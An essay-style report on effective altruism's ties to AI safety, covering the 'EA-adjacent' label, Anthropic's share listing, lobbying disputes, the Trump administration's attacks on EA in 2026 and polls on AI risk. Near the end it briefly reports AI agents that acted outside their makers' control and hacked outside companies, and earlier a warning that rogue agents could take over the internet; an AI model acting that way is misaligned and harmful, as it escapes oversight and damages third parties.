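People who share EA's ideas or social circles but don't want the name often call themselves "EA-adjacent". In a 2025 essay, a writer within the movement blamed the habit on FTX. The writer argued that people who had been happy to call themselves effective altruists before November 2022 lost their best-known donor and more than half of the movement's expected money within days, and that because EA was the center of their world, they assumed everyone else was thinking about its disgrace too. Surveys after the collapse fit the idea that they overestimated public attention, since hardly anyone outside the movement connected it with FTX. But the writer called the essay incomplete speculation, and the habit is older than the scandal. Some people in EA fields, especially in Britain, already avoided the label before 2020, partly because they saw EA as a question about how to do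 good, which seemed an odd thing to adopt as an identity.

Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, responded to the debate by saying he was still an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent" (*Neel Nanda's Quick takes*). He added that FTX had been a good reminder not to do evil.

Holly Elmore, who left EA to work for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, thinks others should consider leaving too. She had wanted "effective altruist" to mean anyone who works out the best way to improve the world and then does it. She thinks she lost that argument around 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism began to concentrate on producing a committed core and steering it into a few careers. In her view, a small group now controls the money and the teaching materials, so it decides what the name means. She thinks members who keep explaining that they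 aren't like the others should ask whether the label describes them. She says they can keep their friends and stay in the conversation without it, but admits that funding is harder to give up.

Elmore's case shows that shame over FTX cannot be everyone's motive for dropping the label. She thought EA had taken too much blame for financial crimes that a handful of people committed without the movement's knowledge. She instead blamed members for helping OpenAI and Anthropic look safer than they are. In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she accused the movement of a "serious courage problem" about opposing AI companies. One objection to her argument is that she was unusually deeply involved in the movement. A reader who works in global development replied that he called himself an effective altruist because he agreed with the principles, and had never felt bound by what an inner circle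 in AI decided.

### Why people let go of the name

FTX's collapse clearly drove some people away from effective altruism. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for a meeting of EA leaders, much of the movement adopted a "PR mentality" after the collapse. Others left more out of anger than embarrassment. Some felt that EA's leaders had missed or ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried, and a few had lost trust earlier over the movement's tolerance of far-right views.

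There is less direct evidence of political caution. Many people working on AI in Silicon Valley believe that EA was behind Altman's firing, which gives an executive a good reason to avoid the label. Commenters on the EA Forum also pointed out that far more people from their circles now hold positions close to power, where saying what you think can be risky. But political caution is a motive that other people attribute to Anthropic's leaders. Daniela Amodei didn't give Wired this reason, and she spoke before the Trump administration attacked EA in 2026.

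Elmore and Hendrycks are the clearest cases of real disagreement with EA. Elmore thinks EA is too friendly to the companies building advanced AI, while Hendrycks objects to a moral theory. People at Anthropic may have the opposite complaint from Elmore's, since they have already chosen to build such systems and effective altruists still argue over whether anyone should.

Many people also joined the field who had never been effective altruists, so they had no label to drop. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the scandal and the surge of interest in AI came at almost the same time. Even if FTX had survived, effective altruists would probably have become a smaller share of the field as it grew.

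*The soul of EA is in trouble*, by the writer who blamed the "adjacent" habit on FTX, describes a fictionalized retreat, mostly on AI, held by a local EA group that has taken a neutral name. Three or four of the roughly 25 people there are vegetarian, whereas the writer would once have expected around 70%. A talk on earning to give leaves most of the audience unmoved and offends a few. The writer also reports real conversations with graduates of a course by BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety, who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk.

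These are one insider's impressions, and they don't measure how common such graduates are. If they are common, the intellectual tie between effective altruism and AI safety has weakened in a way that funding totals don't show. A person can do useful work on AI safety without ever comparing it with malaria or factory farming, and many in the field would see no problem with that. The writer fears that organizations that play down extinction to attract talent will eventually forget why they wanted that talent.

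### Is it dishonest to keep a distance?

Critics who call the distancing evasive object that Anthropic is coy about facts anyone can look up while asking the public to trust it on far larger matters. Most of them don't insist on the label. They would have accepted it if Daniela Amodei had said, for example, that her husband was prominent in EA but she kept her own involvement small. They also see a free-rider problem, because Anthropic drew staff and money from the movement, and each successful person who disowns it leaves those who remain with a worse reputation.

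Others argue that the label misleads. Outsiders who hear "effective altruist" tend to picture a type of person, perhaps a tech worker, instead of a way of choosing charities. The label can also make a researcher sound partisan when she wants to be judged on her evidence. And AI safety now includes many people with no link to EA, so the label doesn't fit the field as a whole.

Both sides can be right. A broad field has good reason not to carry the name of one movement, and anyone may decline to identify with it, but neither point excuses an executive for being vague about her own company's history. Saying "I don't use that label" would have been unobjectionable, but her critics could fairly call her evasive for suggesting that she knew little about EA and that the term was outdated.

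The surveys after FTX's collapse measured what people thought of EA, but they did not test whether avoiding the name wins support for AI safety proposals. The effect on the general public may be small, since few Americans had heard of the movement. It could be larger among technology executives and officials, who know the name and often dislike it.

### Signs of recovery

Robinson told AFP in November 2026, "We're on an up right now," and pointed to attendance at an EA conference in New York the month before (eNCA). He has a reason to describe the movement favorably, and conference attendance is weak evidence of recovery, because EA's London event grew even in 2023, while new giving pledges were collapsing. Robinson also said that scrutiny since the summer had made people curious about the movement. That is plausible, but any group in the headlines would attract curiosity.

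He also insisted that EA is not the same as AI safety, and that global health had received much more money than AI "for many years". That may soon stop being true of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. If it commits more than $1 billion to AI in 2026, that will be about as much as it gave to all causes in 2025, although it is also raising its global health spending.

EA's own institutions have meanwhile moved closer to AI. 80,000 Hours, which once helped people compare causes before choosing a career, has made AI its strategic focus. Some university groups have become AI safety groups. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that some people now regard EA as a "legacy movement" that will fade as AI safety rises. It proposes that EA instead take on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power.

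Effective altruists still work throughout the AI industry. Forlini reports that many have joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, motivated both by what AI might achieve and by the harm it might do. The most prominent example is Karnofsky, who moved from an organization that funds AI safety to a company that builds AI systems.

### Money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That money belongs to the company. Employees got rich because their existing shares now had a public price, though staff usually can't sell until some months after a listing.

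Critics expect much of this wealth to go to EA. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) predicted "billions and billions of dollars" for a movement it calls a dangerous cult. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) described new billionaires and multimillionaires who are openly effective altruists, secretly so, or at least "EA-curious". The last group could include almost anyone who has read about EA, and people who are curious about it won't necessarily give it money.

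Anthropic's co-founders have reportedly pledged to donate 80% of their equity. A pledge is less certain than a completed donation, and the reported pledge doesn't commit them to EA causes, so all the money could go to hospitals or universities. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donations, though it doesn't name Anthropic and says it is unclear how much will arrive or when.

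The fall in Anthropic's share price is another reason for caution. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen toward $1 trillion by November 28, according to Nolan. The Future Fund's grantees had also relied on a donor's paper fortune, which disappeared when FTX collapsed.

### Anthropic's break with safety advocates

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety, spoke to the crowd. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it was the company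 most likely "to get everyone killed".

Anthropic had counted such people among its closest allies for most of its history. Its founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. They hoped that a careful company could succeed commercially and push its rivals to compete on safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to this vision, but the critics think it is racing toward the danger it was founded to prevent.

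Some people have extended the break to personal relationships. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell to the EA Forum that speaks for PauseAI, told readers who work at AI labs that "we will not be friends", but offered to help any who wanted to leave.

Others are disappointed in Anthropic but haven't given up on it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for taking bold stands that required real sacrifice, but thought its leaked draft of an AI bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. He traced much of the disagreement about Anthropic to how hard people think the safety problem is. Anthropic looks like the best company to have in the lead if care and good management are enough to solve the problem, but if it is much harder, even the most careful company could build something it can't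 control.

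## How did effective altruism become a political charge against AI safety?

Critics took the charge to Washington in October 2023, a month before the OpenAI crisis, when they objected to who was paying the salaries of congressional advisers. Opponents of AI regulation later adopted the charge, and by September 2026 the Trump administration was using EA's name against people who wanted to slow AI development. There was good evidence for the original complaint, but there is much less for the later claim that worry about AI comes from one odd movement.

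### Fellows in Congress

On October 13, 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

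US law lets non-profits pay such salaries, and other groups do too. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to focus on catastrophic risk. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. He promised to put any returns into philanthropy.

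Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench the few companies able to meet its terms. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Both could be right, since a rich company might pay more than a start-up to comply and still afford it more easily. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, which doesn't fit the idea of a joint plan.

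Open Philanthropy often funded the think tanks that Congress turned to for advice. It had given $97 million in two grants to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner worked. RAND, a large policy research institute, received more than $15 million from it in 2023, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that September. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon calls a well-known effective altruist, had shown a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. He asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that he made the request because the draft wasn't final, and that funders did not influence its analysis.

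The complaint about secrecy was the strongest part of the case, because lawmakers can only take an adviser's background into account if someone discloses it. Horizon said that it did not screen fellows for their beliefs about AI. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it did not expect any particular worldview.

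Bordelon also noted that Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Five weeks later, D'Angelo helped fire Altman. His Asana seat was a business tie to EA's largest donor, but it is weak evidence that he shared the donor's philosophy.

Other outlets quickly simplified the story. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation described a "left-wing" organization with a vast network. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which fits poorly with the "left-wing" label.

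### AI security and California's bill

By early 2024 the argument had spread to AI security, which includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. RAND was working on the problem, so critics could ask whether EA was shaping security policy as well. It was fair to raise RAND's funding, but a defense official who had never heard of EA would also want to keep advanced models from foreign spies.

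The next dispute was over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and could have faced lawsuits if the models caused a catastrophe. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Some opponents presented the bill as EA's fears written into law.

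Most of the arguments against SB 1047 didn't depend on who was behind it. Opponents said that it would hold developers responsible for what others did with freely released models, drive start-ups out of California and regulate harms nobody had yet observed. Supporters replied that the cost threshold exempted nearly every start-up. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting to how it was drafted because it singled out models by size and ignored smaller ones used in risky settings. Someone who shared all of EA's fears could have made the same objection.

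### Sacks and the Pentagon

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, expanded the complaint about funding into a theory about the whole field. He argues that organizations linked to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that spreads fear to win tougher regulation. Sacks has argued against EA for several years, according to Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026). He says companies like Anthropic talk about safety so that the coming rules will hurt their competitors, and that the final aim is global control of AI by bureaucrats.

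The theory accuses Anthropic's leaders both of cynically exaggerating the danger to hold back rivals and of believing in EA's ideas. These accusations are in tension, because EA's ideas would matter little to cynics, and believers would want the rules even if they hurt their own company. Some people may have both motives, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked EA against Anthropic during a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026 (Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations confirms the date), Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. His post, which the EA Forum thread *Department of War* reproduces, accused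 Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". Forlini quotes the "sanctimonious rhetoric" remark alongside attacks from September, but Hegseth made it more than six months earlier.

Hegseth also had a different target: he used EA as a name for Silicon Valley moralizing in general. The dispute concerned surveillance and weapons, and many people object to both without any theory about future generations or human extinction. One commenter in the thread pointed out that Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and only thought the technology too unreliable.

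Forum members disagreed about how to respond. One said EA had a public-relations problem with half of the American political spectrum and was making it worse with "virtue signaling". Another said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement, even though Anthropic's leaders had firmly declined the EA label.

### September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, the heads of rival AI companies called for slower development within nine hours of one another. Dario Amodei was first, with a 3,800-word essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman then agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the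 essay's direction that evening.

Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. Sacks made China his main objection and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their warnings were a bid for regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the companies they govern) or "an election-season psyop". The midterm elections were 51 days away. The dare is a poor test of sincerity, because a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival, and a company that believed AI was dangerous would have good reason to want rules that bind everyone.

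Chip stocks fell when markets opened on Monday, and Trump began posting. He called fears about AI a hoax and claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he presented himself as enough of a guardrail against rogue AI. The same day, he told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over".

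The Defense Department blamed effective altruism, posting a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, then told Fox News that calls for AI safety grew out of a "deep-rooted ideology" that he found "pretty dystopian", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Also that Monday, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defense software company Palantir, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* in The Free Press. The essay called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its followers to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard (Sankar, 2026).

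The administration said it feared that a slowdown would let China win. Futrelle suggests that Trump also feared for the stock market, which AI spending was holding up. Neither reason depends on any claim about EA, but an obscure movement is an easier opponent than four of the most powerful people in technology. Three of the four are also hard to portray as agents of EA, especially Altman after his clash with the OpenAI board.

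### The memo about Amodei

The following week, White House staff began circulating a memo attacking EA. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. It was not an official statement of policy, although an AFP story carried by eNCA calls it "a White House memo".

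The memo claims that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". "Shrimp" refers to the view of some effective altruists that farmed animals, even very small ones, may suffer. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but does not directly tie Amodei to any of them.

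The memo names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who "built the [EA] network", and it calls the family and funding ties "The Anthropic knot". Those ties are real, but the memo exaggerates Dario's role, since he was an early supporter of the movement, not a founder.

Trump's allies had political reasons to single out Dario Amodei rather than Altman or Musk. Sources told Curi and Caputo that the allies saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird". Some Democrats also dislike EA. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, called its beliefs "crazy" and dangerous.

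### Coverage from right and left

Conservative outlets mostly describe EA as a cult or a coordinated network. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". In May 2026, the Breitbart columnist John Nolte wrote that EA's "sinister globalist goal" was to scare the free world into giving up control of AI.

Left-wing critics see EA as a philosophy for the rich. Futrelle, writing in The Nation, ridicules the administration's conspiracy theory but thinks EA has worse faults than pessimism about AI. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, similarly argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. These critics accuse EA of helping billionaires keep their wealth and power, while the right says it is trying to take AI away from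 Americans. Both sides can cite Moskovitz's fortune and Anthropic's family ties.

Critics outside the right also use the word "cult." Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, opens with Musk and SpaceX and applies the word to the belief that superintelligent AI is near and will solve humanity's problems. Some people who hold that belief want AI to develop faster. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Torres also called EA a dangerous cult, and commentators turned their attention from the movement's influence on policy to the money its sympathizers were about to have.

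News explainers are more restrained. Scribner fairly writes that EA "helped shape and fund parts of" the AI safety movement. The AFP story quotes people at an EA conference who say they are not a single bloc. Forlini sees the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to new laws.

Bankman-Fried appears in almost all of this coverage, but each kind uses him differently. Politico used him in 2023 to identify a movement most readers had never heard of. Scribner and AFP use him to explain why its reputation fell. The Nation calls him the movement's "fraud-addled poster boy", and the memo about Amodei mentions him without connecting him to its other complaints. Neither Scribner nor the AFP story mentions the OpenAI board, though the firing might seem more relevant because it involved directors with EA ties and control of an AI company. A fraud conviction is much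 easier to explain than a boardroom dispute whose causes people still argue about.

These articles are examples, not a measured trend. Showing that hostile coverage had grown, or that conservative outlets had become harsher than left-wing ones, would require coding a large sample of stories by date and outlet.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Concluding that a belief is false because it came from EA is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A system trained to pursue the wrong goal is equally dangerous whether an effective altruist or a Pentagon engineer first described the problem. People also worried about such machines before the movement existed.

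Where experts got their views matters when someone asks the public to trust them because they agree. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to call a danger serious when it is as when it isn't. If four experts reach that verdict independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. If all four took the verdict from the same course and would have repeated it anyway, their agreement multiplies the odds by at most three, the same as one expert's verdict.

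The Washington network that Bordelon described lies between these cases. A senator could have heard similar warnings from a Horizon fellow, a RAND witness and a Georgetown researcher, all of whom depended on Open Philanthropy's money. The funder could have produced this agreement without changing anyone's mind, just by hiring people who already agreed with it. Skeptics would then be rarer among the advisers than in the profession as a whole. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's principles for AI, thought Congress might not notice the conflicts of interest because "it's all kind of hidden".

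But this is a reason to give those experts' views less weight, not to believe the opposite. Someone who ignored every EA-funded expert would be left with no opinion about the danger and no reason to call it a hoax.

Many people with no known tie to EA also worry about AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. The Center for AI Safety organized the statement with EA money behind it, but the signatories' expertise didn't depend on that money. Warnings from Altman, Musk and Hassabis are weaker evidence, because regulation could benefit their companies. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian called the fear of cataclysm "speculative science fiction". Extinction is still a forecast, but by September 2026 AI agents had acted outside their makers' control and hacked into outside companies. This is the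 best evidence for concern, because engineers of any philosophy could study how it happened without relying on anyone's authority.

EA's opponents also have a financial stake in the debate. Huang sells chips, and a slowdown would reduce demand for them. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon. If having a stake in the outcome were enough to refute an argument, it would refute theirs as well as Anthropic's.

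### What the polls can show

Many people outside EA also worry about AI. Politico's September 2026 poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The combined share was 70% among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% among Trump's. About half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

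Later polls also found widespread concern about AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% held that view and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

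Forlini cites the Politico figure to suggest that anti-AI feeling grew after the administration's campaign began. The poll can't support this, because it surveyed 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, starting the day after the four executives' warnings and ending as the attacks on EA were beginning. Respondents could have been reacting to Amodei, Trump, news of the hacks or none of these.

An earlier poll doesn't provide a baseline either. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters in late May and early June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. That poll asked voters whether extinction was likely, while the poll that found 63% asked all adults whether there was at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Only 6% in the earlier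 poll named AI as one of their top two issues.

To measure the campaign's effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after it, and compare people who had seen the attacks with similar people who hadn't. An experiment would be better, in which researchers showed the "Americanism" post to a random half of a sample and then asked everyone about AI risk.
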